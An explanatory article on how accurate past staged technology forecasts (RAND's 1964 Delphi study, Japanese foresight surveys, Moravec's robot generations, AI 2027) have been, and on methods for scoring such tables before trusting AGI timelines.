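# How accurate staged technology timeline tables have been, and how far to trust those for AGI

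## What a staged technology timeline table is

A staged technology timeline table lists successive technical milestones, or stages, with a date or range of dates for each. One table from the 1960s runs from the first Moon landing through a permanent lunar base to a landing on Mars. Some recent ones run from AI systems that write software to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, although forecasters define the term differently. Government agencies, panels of experts and individual scientists have produced such tables for more than sixty years. Many of the dates have passed, so a reader can compare old forecasts with events before deciding how far to trust a new one.

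*Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) traces modern technology forecasting to a 1945 survey for the US Army Air Forces and to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that began work for the Air Force soon afterwards. Technology forecasting covers a technology's invention, performance and spread as well as its timing. A staged table concentrates on timing and arranges the expected developments in successive stages.

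### Three kinds of claim

Anyone who publishes such a table makes three kinds of claim: that each stage will happen, when it will happen, and how the stages will be ordered and spaced. Suppose that in 1990 someone forecast stage A for 2000, stage B for 2010 and stage C for 2020. The invented outcomes below show how this forecast could be right on one kind of claim and wrong on another.

| What happens | A | B | C | How the forecast fares |
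|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late start | 2008 | 2018 | 2028 | Every date is eight years out; order and spacing are exact |
| Half speed | 2010 | 2030 | 2050 | Order is right; the dates are further out at each stage |
| Swapped stages | 2012 | 2009 | 2021 | Two dates are close; the order is wrong |
| Missing stage | 2000 | 2010 | Never | Two dates are exact; the last stage does not happen |

Which failure matters depends on how someone uses the table. A person who saw A arrive in 2008 and trusted only the spacing could have added ten years and been right about B. The same approach would have been badly wrong in the half-speed world, where the first gap is already twice as long as forecast.

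### Four examples

The 1960s space table comes from RAND's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), which collected expert estimates on six subjects, including scientific breakthroughs, automation, space and weapons. Japan has run similar national surveys every five years since 1971, each looking about thirty years ahead. Yokoo (2011) describes the first five in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* The fifth, in 1992, covered 1,149 topics.

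In *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991), working alone, gave each of four robot generations its own decade. He based this timeline on the growth of computing power and a loose parallel with the evolution of animal brains. The most recent example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive. A small group of forecasters published it in April 2025, and it includes a four-row table.

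The rows below come from these four works. Lead time is the number of years between when a forecast was made and the date it names.

| Forecast | Stage | Date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and Helmer, 1964 | Automatic decision-making in industrial and national planning | 1979 (middle half of answers: 1977–1997) | 15 years |
| | Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 (1980–2000) | 22 years |
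| | Machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 (1984–2000) | 26 years |
| Japanese survey of 1992, in Yokoo | Widespread use of a system for searching an electronic library of text, images and film | 2005 | 13 years |
| | AI technology that mimics the brain's thought process developed | 2017 | 25 years |
| | Link between thought and the activity of neurons clarified | 2018 | 26 years |
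| Moravec, 1991 | General-purpose robots with the competence of a reptile | 2000–2010 | 9–19 years |
| | Robots that learn like a small mammal | 2010–2020 | 19–29 years |
| | Robots that reason like a human | 2030–2040 | 39–49 years |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Superhuman coder: does the best human coder's work in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 | About 2 years |
| | Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all cognitive tasks in AI research | August 2027 | Over 2 years |
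| | Superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | Under 3 years |

The longer the lead time, the less precision a reader should expect from a forecast. In the RAND forecasts for the nearer decades, the spread of expert answers was on average about as wide as the lead time, so an event 20 years off typically had a 20-year spread. An error of five years is small for Moravec's last row but large for any row of *AI 2027*. The date from which lead time is measured also matters. The *AI 2027* team drafted its first version in early 2024, more than a year before publication, and a year is a large share of so short a lead time. Each edition of a table should be treated as a separate forecast, because forecasters revise their dates. Moravec expected lizard-like robots by 2010 in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, but his later table in *Robots*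 has them at 2020.

The wording of a stage determines what counts as reaching it. The Japanese topics fall into four kinds: scientists clarify a mechanism (elucidation), engineers develop a technique, the technique enters practical use, or its use becomes widespread (diffusion). The 1992 survey, for instance, listed practical use of gene therapy for many gene-defect diseases, with the date 2016. These stages can be years apart. Respondents to Japan's ninth survey, published in 2010, expected a drug against the spread of cancer by 2023 but did not expect general clinical use until 2032, so mistaking the laboratory result for the clinical one would shift the forecast by nine years.

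The tables also differ in what determines the order of their rows. Gordon and Helmer asked about each event separately and then sorted the events by date, so the order simply follows from the dates. Moravec's order is itself a conjecture that robots would master perception and movement before they acquired human-like reasoning. In *AI 2027*, the definitions guarantee much of the order. A system that can do all the cognitive work of AI research can also do the coding, so a superhuman AI researcher cannot precede a superhuman coder. The forecasters therefore deserve little credit if that order holds, and their forecast should be judged mainly on the dates and the gaps between them.

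### How a Delphi panel arrives at a date

The RAND and Japanese dates come from the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s and 1960s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously in two or more rounds, and between rounds they see the group's earlier answers. RAND wanted a group's judgement without the drawbacks of a meeting, where a forceful or eminent speaker can sway the rest.

The Japanese surveys use two rounds. In the first, each expert separately estimates when each topic will come true. For each topic, the organisers then work out the median date and the range that holds the middle half of the answers. In the second round, they send the same questions with this summary, and each expert may keep or change their earlier answer. The second-round median becomes the date in the table.

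Gordon and Helmer used four rounds, about two months apart. They approached some 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least once. Just over half of the 82 worked or consulted for RAND. In the first round, they asked the panel on scientific breakthroughs to name inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and they reduced the replies to 49 items. In the second round, each expert divided a probability for each item among several future periods. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to work out the year by which each expert gave the item a 50% chance, then took the median of those years across the panel. In the third round, they told the experts where the panel agreed and asked dissenters for their reasons. In the fourth, they passed on those reasons and asked for a last estimate.

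Forecast dates could move by decades during the process. The median date for widespread use of personality-control drugs started at 2050, fell to 2000 and ended at 1983. The organisers had made the question more precise and the panel's membership had changed, so they were unsure what had caused the shift.

### What a median date means

Gordon and Helmer called the dates in their table "break-even" dates, meaning that the event was as likely to come after the date as before it. Their date of 1986 for thermonuclear power therefore meant a 50% chance of fusion power by then, not a prediction that it would arrive that year. If a panel's odds were sound, about half the events in a long table would come later than their dates or not at all. When Gordon and Helmer asked for the year by which an event was 90% likely, the typical answer was 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. At that ratio, an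 event that was 50% likely within 20 years would be 90% likely within 36.

The middle half of the answers shows how far apart the experts' central estimates were and is not a margin of error. For fusion, it ran from 1980 to 2000. If every expert had answered 1986, the range would have had no width, even if they all seriously doubted that date. An individual's probability range does show that person's uncertainty. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which supplies the reasoning behind the first row of *AI 2027*, gives such ranges. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

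A median can also hide disagreement about whether a stage will happen at all. RAND's panel on scientific breakthroughs gave a median of 2020 for a direct link between brain and computer that would extend human intelligence, but the upper quartile was "never". The wording of the question can change the median too. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

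Experts can agree and still be wrong. Over the RAND rounds, the range covering the middle half of answers narrowed, typically to five eighths of its original width, but part of any such narrowing comes from people moving towards the group. Gordon and Helmer conceded that feedback exerts a mild social pressure. Yokoo observes that some respondents adopt the mainstream view in the second round, and that a median can hide the views of a minority with better foresight. Experts who rely on the same information can also make the same mistake, which another round of questions will not reveal.

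In a 1973 RAND study, *An Experiment in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Brown asked people for probabilities and scored them once the facts were known. The true answers tended to fall in the tails of the distributions, which respondents had thought unlikely. Yet only four of the 31 subjects outscored the consensus, so pooling opinions does help, even if it does not make the pooled answer right. In another RAND study, *Delphi Assessment* (1974), Sackman called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He based this on the method's design, including its sampling and its use of experts, rather than on a count of failed dates. Gordon and Helmer had already replied that such objections apply with more force to less systematic ways of using expert judgement. That is a fair defence of running a Delphi survey, but not a reason to believe a particular date.

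### Forecast, plan, target and scenario

A staged technology timeline table pairs stages with dates, and it can present a forecast, a plan, a target or a scenario. A forecast is what its author expects to happen. A plan sets out what an organisation intends to do and has begun to arrange. A target is a date by which someone wants a thing done, such as President Kennedy's 1961 goal of a Moon landing before the decade was out. A scenario describes in detail one course that events might take. The labels don't reliably show which of these a table contains. Gordon and Helmer, for example, used "forecasting" to mean mapping out possible futures rather than predicting a single one, but still gave each event a median date.

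Forecasts can reflect plans. The RAND experts agreed remarkably closely on the dates of space events due within 15 years, and Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable that space specialists expected to keep. If such a date slips, the cause may be a budget cut rather than a misjudgement of the technology. The weapons panel's estimates give some idea of how much decisions matter. For more than half the weapons, its members expected a crash programme to cut the wait under existing policy by at least half. A plan should be judged by whether the organisation did what it undertook to do with the resources it received, and a target by the effort it prompted. Missing a target is a failed prediction only if whoever set it also expected to meet it.

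AI forecasts often carry conditions that work in a similar way. Lifland and Jurkovic assume no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no serious disruption of supply chains. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later revision by the *AI 2027* team, gives dates assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slows the work down and AGI arrives late, the delay is only weak evidence against such a forecast. But a reader who needs to know when AGI will actually arrive has to allow for the delays that the forecasters left out.

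Scenario writing has long been distinct from expert polling. Time's *The Futurists* contrasted the defence analyst Herman Kahn, who dramatised alternative futures, with RAND, which questioned experts repeatedly. *AI 2027* belongs to both traditions. It presents itself as one of many possible futures, but also states that its goal is predictive accuracy. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year. Their medians were later, because a long tail of late possibilities puts the median after the most likely year. For the superhuman coder, Jurkovic's median was 2028, Lifland's was 2030, and the median from three professional forecasters was 2033.

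In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the scenario's timeline matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when writing began. Kokotajlo's median then moved later, but shifting the whole story by a year or two would have taken so much work that the team changed little. Lifland also explained why a scenario cannot consist only of the most likely events. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, it will probably not happen in any given month, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%. The individual details of a good scenario are therefore improbable, and counting the wrong ones is a poor test of it. If the authors have also published probabilities for the dates, however, the medians are the forecast to score, and the scenario's table shows one of the paths they considered.

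## How to score an old table

Scoring an old table takes six steps. The grader decides what each row means, finds out whether and when the predicted event happened, chooses how close a prediction must be to count as a hit, computes the timing error, decides how to treat events that never happened, and compares the result with a naive guess. The choices made at each step can change the verdict.

A study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy illustrates all six. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts that look ten or more years ahead. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins and a team at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, the oldest of which was Gordon and Helmer's 1964 RAND report. Fewer than a third of the forecasts the team could check were about technology, and the rest were about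 population, the economy, energy, natural resources and the environment.

### Fix what each row means

A grader should write down what would count as the event before looking up the outcome, because anyone who already knows the outcome can easily interpret the row to fit it.

Some rows need little interpretation. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. He contrasts it with a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which this forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Another 1964 forecast, of "reliable" weather forecasts, did not specify how accurate they had to be.

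The grader can drop vague rows, interpret them by a fixed dictionary, or score them under both a strict and a generous reading. Dropping them leaves a cleaner sample but lets a forecaster escape judgement by writing vaguely. Mullins's team used a dictionary in which "a few" meant three, "several" meant four to ten, "most" meant more than half, "soon" meant one to five years, and "significant" growth meant more than 15%. The team treated "will", "should" and "likely" as predictions that the event would happen, and excluded forecasts that something "may" or "could" happen. These rules removed only eight forecasts and left 761 that the team considered assessable.

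A dictionary of fixed word meanings keeps graders consistent, which matters when there are hundreds of rows. But it may assign meanings the forecaster didn't intend, and it treats "likely" the same as "will". For a table of four or five rows, it is better to score each row under two readings of its wording, because the grader can then see which verdicts change and how much the total depends on them.

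### Find out whether and when it happened

Mullins's team looked for at least two independent sources for each outcome and asked experts when sources conflicted or were missing. If two sources gave slightly different years, the team averaged them. A senior analyst then reviewed each result. About 15% of the outcomes have only one source, usually because one body, such as a United Nations agency, publishes the only figures.

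The team also recorded how much interpretation each check required. Only 22% of the checked forecasts needed none, while 41% needed a moderate amount or a lot. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check decades later. Muehlhauser cites a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. The two sources Mullins's team found gave substantially different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Other forecasts in the study concerned Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which no longer exist.

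The date also depends on whether the row means a first example or widespread use. Mullins counts a forecast that flying cars will exist as realised, but counts a forecast that they will be commonplace as unrealised.

Sometimes the event is older than the forecast. In 1964, the RAND panel expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. Taken literally, the forecast was 42 years too late. A forecast of a future event can be too late by no more than its lead time, which here was 20 years. A larger error therefore suggests that the panel had something more advanced in mind, as Mullins's analysts suspected. The grader should list such a row separately rather than average it with genuine errors.

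Mullins's team established outcomes for 435 of the 761 forecasts, or 57%, and left out the rest for lack of time or information. Of the forecasts they checked, 152 were hits, a rate of 35%. The rate for the full set would be 20% if all the unchecked forecasts were misses and 63% if they were all hits. Neither extreme is likely, but the 35% covers only the forecasts the team could check. With a short table, a grader can and should try to establish the outcome of every row.

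### Choose how near counts as a hit

Few events arrive in exactly the forecast year, so the grader has to decide how much error to allow. Mullins counted a forecast as correct if the event came within 30% of the lead time before or after the forecast date. If the forecast gave a range of years, the event had to fall within that range.

| Lead time | Allowed error | Example for a forecast made in 1990 |
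|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3 years either way | 2000: hit if it happens in 1997–2003 |
| 20 years | 6 years either way | 2010: hit if it happens in 2004–2016 |
| 30 years | 9 years either way | 2020: hit if it happens in 2011–2029 |

A proportional window makes sense because uncertainty grows the further ahead people forecast, and the RAND experts' answers spread out roughly in proportion to that distance. But it also means that a longer forecast can be off by more years and still count as a hit. If an event comes seven years late, a 10-year or 20-year forecast is a miss, but a 30-year forecast is a hit.

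One of the study's main findings was that no time frame was more accurate than another. Mullins found hit rates of 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 37% for longer ones. These rates measure accuracy relative to lead time, so a 30-year forecast had three times as much room for error as a ten-year one and is less useful to a planner who needs the right year.

A fixed window, such as five years either way, would suit that planner better, although almost any very short-range forecast would count as a success. Someone with a deadline needs to know whether the event happened by the forecast date. Under that rule, an event that comes ten years early is a success, but Mullins's rule can count it as a failure, even if the original forecast said "by 2000". Graders should therefore count early and late misses separately and try more than one window. Mullins also tried windows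 from the exact year up to 100% of the lead time.

If a forecaster gave probabilities, the grader doesn't need a window and can instead test calibration, which is whether events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. If Gordon and Helmer's break-even dates were well calibrated, about half the events should have happened by their dates. Muehlhauser points out that a forecaster who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence and badly if they claimed 90%. Most old forecasts state no probability, so a grader can't tell which applies.

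The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For each event, the grader subtracts the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not) from the stated probability and squares the result, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 90% to something that did not happen scores 0.81 on that event, and one who gave it 60% scores 0.36. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

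### Compute the signed timing error

A hit rate shows how many rows came close, but not how far out the others were or in which direction. For that, the grader needs the signed timing error:

signed timing error = actual year − forecast year

The error is the actual year minus the forecast year, so a positive error means the event came later than forecast. A forecast of 1990 for something that happened in 1987 has an error of −3 years. If the forecast is a range, Mullins measures from its midpoint. A forecast that something will stay the same has no arrival date, so it can only be scored as right or wrong.

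The average signed error shows whether forecasts tended to be too early or too late, but large errors can cancel out. Errors of −10 and +10 years average zero, while their average absolute error, which ignores the sign, is ten years. A grader should report both. In Mullins's sample, forecasts from quantitative trends had an average signed error of +0.6 years but an average absolute error of 5.4 years. The median is also worth giving, since one extreme error can dominate the mean of a short table.

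The same error in years matters more for a short forecast than for a long one. The elapsed-time ratio accounts for this. It is the time an event actually took divided by the forecast time. An event five years late has a ratio of 1.5 if the forecast time was ten years and about 1.17 if it was 30. Mullins's 30% window includes ratios from 0.7 to 1.3.

A signed error that stays the same across stages suggests a late start. In the late-start case of the invented 1990 table of stages A, B and C, every error is +8, while the ratios fall from 1.8 to about 1.3. A constant ratio suggests instead that the forecaster misjudged the pace, as in the half-speed case, where every ratio is 2 and the errors grow from +10 to +20 to +30.

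### Treat the rows that never happened

An event that has not happened has no actual year, so its signed error can't be calculated, but the error does have a known minimum. If an event forecast for 1984 had still not happened by 2018, its error was at least +34 years, and that minimum grows each year until the event happens. Statisticians call such data censored.

Leaving out events that haven't happened yet makes forecasters look more cautious than they were. Suppose a forecaster expected four events in 2000, and they arrive in 1995, 2000, 2010 and 2030. A grader in 2005 who counts only the events that have happened finds that they arrived an average of 2.5 years early, and concludes that the forecaster expected things too late. The same calculation gives an average delay of about 1.7 years in 2011 and 8.8 years in 2031, because it now includes the later events.

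The expert panels in Mullins's study show how large this effect can be. After trimming, the sample contained 58 panel forecasts, nearly all from the RAND report. Of the events forecast, 19 had happened, with a median error of −6 years. That median leaves out the other 39 events, so on its own it makes the panel seem too pessimistic about the pace of change.

If the 39 RAND events not recorded as completed had still not happened by 2018, including them would raise the median error to at least +18 years. No forecast in the sample looked more than 36 years ahead, so the latest RAND date was 2000, and any event that had not happened by 2018 was at least 18 years late. None of the 19 completed events was more than ten years late, so the median of all 58 would fall among the other 39. The forecasts, which looked cautious when only completed events were counted, would then be much too early.

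The calibration test supports the same conclusion. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about half of the 58 events would have happened by their dates, but only 33% had happened at all. Mullins's general finding that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late has the same weakness, because it is also based only on events that happened.

The simplest way to avoid this mistake is to print the number of unrealised rows beside every average. A grader can also rank all the rows by lateness, using the minimum error for unrealised ones, and report the median as "at least" so many years if it falls among the unrealised rows. For larger samples, a grader can use survival analysis to estimate how the chance of arrival changes over time. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. None of these methods can show whether a missing event will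 eventually happen.

Graders also need a rule for partial outcomes. Mullins cites a forecast that solar cells would reach 40% efficiency by 2005, but they reached only 36%. A grader can record this as partly realised, as the Japanese surveys do, but should not count it as a success without saying so.

#### What trimming removed

Mullins also removed 12 forecasts with timing errors of more than 23 years, to keep extreme values from distorting the statistics. All 12 were misses, and removing them raised the overall hit rate by about one percentage point. Nine of the predicted events happened earlier than forecast and three later. Five had happened before the forecast was even made, which suggests misreadings like the one involving the bazooka.

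It is reasonable to remove a misreading but not a large genuine error, because large errors are part of what the grader wants to measure. Three of the 12 removed forecasts came from panels. One was the bazooka forecast, another was for an event that came 29 years early, and the third was for a communications technology expected in 1984 that arrived in 2009. Without the third, no event in the record of completed panel forecasts was more than ten years late. Censoring also kept events that had yet to arrive out of that record.

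### Compare with a naive guess

A hit rate of 40% might be excellent for hard questions and poor for easy ones. As Muehlhauser notes, anyone can get a good record by predicting things that are nearly certain. The grader therefore needs to know how well someone with no special insight would have done.

Mullins compared each forecasting method with a random guess. The longest forecast was for 36 years ahead and the largest error after trimming was 23 years, so Mullins assumed an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. For a ten-year forecast, the 30% window covers seven calendar years, so the chance of a random hit is 7/59, or 12%. For a 30-year forecast, the window covers 19 years and the chance is 32%. The average chance over lead times from one to 36 years is 21%.

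Expert panels scored 10 hits out of 58, or 17%, which does not support Mullins's conclusion that every method did better than guessing. The conclusion rests on a misreading of the statistical test. The test assumed that a method was at least as good as guessing, and rejected that assumption only if the method scored too low for chance to be a likely explanation. For the panels the p-value was 0.302, meaning that a method with a true hit rate of 21%, the rate for guessing, would score 10 hits or fewer about 30% of the time. Mullins therefore could not reject the assumption, but this does not prove that the panels beat guessing. A forecaster who made only one forecast and missed would also pass this test.

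To show that a method beats guessing, the grader has to rule out the hypothesis that it does no better. Quantitative trend analysis passes this test easily, with 38 hits out of 78. Expert panels cannot pass because their hit rate is below the guess rate. An appendix to the study also reports 9 hits out of 61 for the panels in the untrimmed sample, with a p-value of 0.04, which would normally count as evidence that they did worse than guessing. That p-value appears to be a mistake, because those counts and a 21% guess rate give about 0.15. The panels' record does not establish that they were better or worse than guessing.

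The benchmark is also doubtful. It averages over lead times from one year upwards, although the study included only forecasts of ten years or more. Averaging from ten to 36 years instead raises the guess rate from 21% to 25%, which makes the panels look worse by comparison. But the model also assumes that every event happens within 59 years. A forecast of an event that never happens is wrong whatever date it gives, so a random guesser would have scored lower on the RAND list than the model implies. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, did not find this model convincing.

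Better baselines are available if someone records them when the forecast is made. Muehlhauser suggests polling broadly educated people on the same questions at that time, or extending the existing trend in a straight line. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political forecasting, each question had a fixed set of answers, so the odds of being right by chance were known in advance. For an old technology table, a useful check is to compare it with a sceptic who says "not by that date" to every row. This sceptic would have been right on at least two thirds of the 58 panel forecasts, but would have missed all 19 events that did happen.

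### Why old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser looked for evidence on long-range forecasting because Open Philanthropy makes such forecasts when it awards grants. He concluded that past exercises offer little of value, for seven reasons. Four of them make old forecasts hard to score: the forecasts are often vague, the data needed to check them may be missing, forecasters seldom state their confidence, and there is usually no baseline. The other three would apply even to a perfectly scored table.

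Forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate. Muehlhauser found that even the best-known forecasting exercises had no concrete plan for checking the results, and few had forecasters compete on the same questions. A poor record might therefore understate how accurate forecasters could be if they expected to be scored.

The studies also cannot show why some forecasts did better than others. In Mullins's sample, method is almost inseparable from source, because all the qualitative trend forecasts come from one NASA document and nearly all the expert-panel forecasts come from RAND. A difference in accuracy between the two methods could equally reflect the subjects, the decade or the people involved. Mullins also tried to predict accuracy from combinations of method, subject, lead time and origin, but no model met the study's standard.

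The last reason is that past exercises may not resemble the forecast being judged. Tetlock's tournaments avoid most of the other problems, but most questions in the later tournaments had horizons of only one to six months. Someone judging an AGI table has to choose between well-designed studies of short-term forecasts and poorly designed studies of long-term ones.

These problems limit what an old table can show, but they do not affect every table equally. Gordon and Helmer stated a probability, for example, so their dates can be tested for calibration. The problems are a bigger obstacle to ranking methods or calculating a precise expected error than to noticing that most of the events a panel forecast had not happened. Muehlhauser still planned for Open Philanthropy to keep recording its own long-range forecasts with probabilities, so that it could score them later.

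### How much depends on the grader

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, published in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, show how different people grade the same forecasts. Kurzweil assessed his own predictions in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He counted 147 and judged 115 "entirely correct", 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and three wrong. The first two groups make up 86%. He was still quoting that figure to Fortune (2017), although he conceded that he had been wrong to expect self-driving cars by 2009.

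Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided Kurzweil's predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group of volunteers on the website Youtopia rated them more harshly. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results of a later, similar exercise on the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2019.

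| Predictions and graders | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 2009, Kurzweil himself | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| For 2009, Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| For 2009, Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| For 2019, outside volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Much of the gap comes from interpretation. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as true because people carried devices in their pockets and wore iPods as pins. He also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and when scoring this he counted music players and cameras as computers. He defended a prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by pointing to image sensors, though he accepted that most kinds of chip did not yet use the technology.

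Timing accounts for some of the rest. Kurzweil labelled predictions "essentially correct" if he thought they were only a few years away, arguing that his book had made predictions for decades rather than single years. Allowing a few extra years is defensible if the grader decides on it beforehand and applies it to every row, but much less convincing if it is used to excuse particular misses after the date has passed.

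The graders did not agree on how many predictions there were. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes an earlier self-assessment in which Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and judged 102 correct or essentially correct. One of Armstrong's volunteers questioned a pair of statements that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Scoring them separately gives 50% accuracy, although the only bold claim was wrong.

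Another reader of Armstrong's results pointed out that a forecaster could turn one view about faster chips into many predictions, about laptops, supercomputers and so on, which would tend to succeed or fail together. The stages of a technology table can also be linked. If each stage depends on the one before, a single delay can make every later row wrong, so four misses may come from only one mistake.

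#### Karnofsky and Luu

A similar dispute concerns futurists in general. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, argued that past thinkers had predicted well enough for people to take forecasts about advanced AI seriously. He had asked the firm Arb Research to grade non-fiction predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these writers because they were famous for their stories rather than for successful predictions, which reduced the risk of selecting only people who had predicted well.

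Arb marked each prediction right, wrong, or ambiguous or a near miss. Karnofsky calculated success rates without the third group. Counting every prediction gives a less favourable picture:

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the third group | Right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
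| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

How a grader treats predictions marked neither right nor wrong matters most in small samples. Of Asimov's ten difficult, dated predictions about technology, five were marked right, one wrong and four neither. His success rate is 83% if the grader ignores those four and 50% if they count as failures.

The engineer Dan Luu reached a much bleaker conclusion. He read well-known futurists' predictions as written and gave no credit for near misses. He found four of 59 predictions on a list of Kurzweil's correct, or 7%. He objected that Karnofsky had left out near misses, and that Arb had given credit for statements that something "may well" happen, which no outcome could refute. He also thought that Kurzweil's successes were mostly safe predictions, such as the continued spread of cochlear implants, and so did little to support his bolder claims.

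Karnofsky and Luu were asking partly different questions. Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people could say anything interesting about the distant future that had a reasonable chance of being right. He accepted that there was no clear benchmark for a "fine" record, and he considered how difficult the predictions had seemed. Luu wanted to know whether the predictions were true as stated. Luu's standard is closer to the right one for a staged timeline table, because the dates and definitions are the substance of the forecast. Many of the predictions in Arb's collection had no clear date, and Arb filled in the author's average time horizon, so a good score on those is little evidence of accurate timing. But Luu's standard alone would treat an event that came one year late like one that never came, so the signed timing error should accompany any strict count.

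The problem remains when a machine does the grading. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had language models find and score predictions in an Asimov article, using a rubric similar to Arb's. One model found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article on different runs. In a representative run with a more consistent model, ten predictions matched ones in Arb's set, and seven of those received the same score as Arb gave. The models generally scored more harshly than Arb's graders. Spicer had them give a reason for each score, so a reader can find the disputed scores and judge them again.

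## How the RAND, Hudson Institute and US defence forecasts turned out

Outside graders have scored three groups of American forecasts: RAND's 1964 study, a list of a hundred innovations that the Hudson Institute published in 1967, and collections of military technology forecasts. The headline success rates range from 18% to 76%, and much of that spread comes from what each grader counted as a success. Several graders also found that computing forecasts did better than the rest.

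### RAND's 1964 study

Gordon and Helmer ran six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. About 15 people answered each panel's questionnaire in a typical round, so every date reflects a small group's opinions. The weapons panel typically looked about 10 years ahead, the automation and space panels 20, and the science panel 25.

The table compares some of their dates with what happened. Gordon and Helmer listed events in order of median date, so where the forecast column gives a range, the median falls between the dates of the neighbouring events in their list. "By 1984" and "by 2000" come from chapters that summarise what the panels expected the world to be like in those years.

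| Panel | Event | Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 | Signed timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | People land on the Moon and return | 1968–1970 | 1969 | Within 1 |
| Space | Global satellite communication system | 1968 | 1969 | +1 |
| Automation | Automated search of legal information | 1974–1979 | 1973, with the Lexis service | −1 to −6 |
| Science | Primitive artificial life, at least as self-replicating molecules | 1986–1990 | 1986, in a German laboratory | 0 to −4 |
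| Science | Control of some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 | 2000, when French doctors reported treating an inherited immune deficiency | 0 |
| Automation | Machine translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | About 2016 | About +40 |
| Automation | Machine that understands IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | 2020s | +30 or more |
| Space | Permanent base on the Moon | By 1984 | Not yet | At least +42 |
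| Science | Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 | Not yet | At least +40 |
| Science | Regional weather control at acceptable cost | 1990 | Not yet | At least +36 |
| Science | General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 | Not yet | At least +32 |
| Space | People land on Mars | By 2000 | Not yet | At least +26 |

These rows have fairly clear outcomes, so they are a poor sample for calculating a hit rate, but in them the panels were either close or wrong by decades. Mullins's larger sample shows a similar pattern. Most of the events that happened came within ten years of their forecast dates, and most of the remaining events had not happened at all.

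The space forecasts were much less accurate for the years after about 1970. In 1964 NASA was already building Apollo, and the panel's dates for the Moon landing and the satellite network were for programmes that already had funding and schedules. For its later dates, the panel seems to have assumed that the effort would continue at the same pace. But NASA's budget peaked in 1966, and no government paid for a lunar base or a crewed Mars landing.

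Small differences in a forecast's wording could change its error by decades. The science panel forecast "automated language translators" for the early 1970s, and in 1970 the US Air Force began using the Systran program to translate Russian. The automation panel's forecast also specified correct grammar, and its date was about 40 years too early.

Before settling on the question in the IQ row, the organisers asked the automation panel when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth. At least a quarter of the answers were "never". The organisers then asked instead about a machine that passes IQ tests, and explained that "comprehend" meant only that the machine could respond to printed questions. By the last round, the middle half of the answers had narrowed to 1984–2000. The clearer question produced much more agreement, but the date was about three decades too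 early.

Gordon and Helmer conceded that many of their questions, perhaps a majority, were ambiguous. They also regretted asking for a single date for developments that were bound to be gradual.

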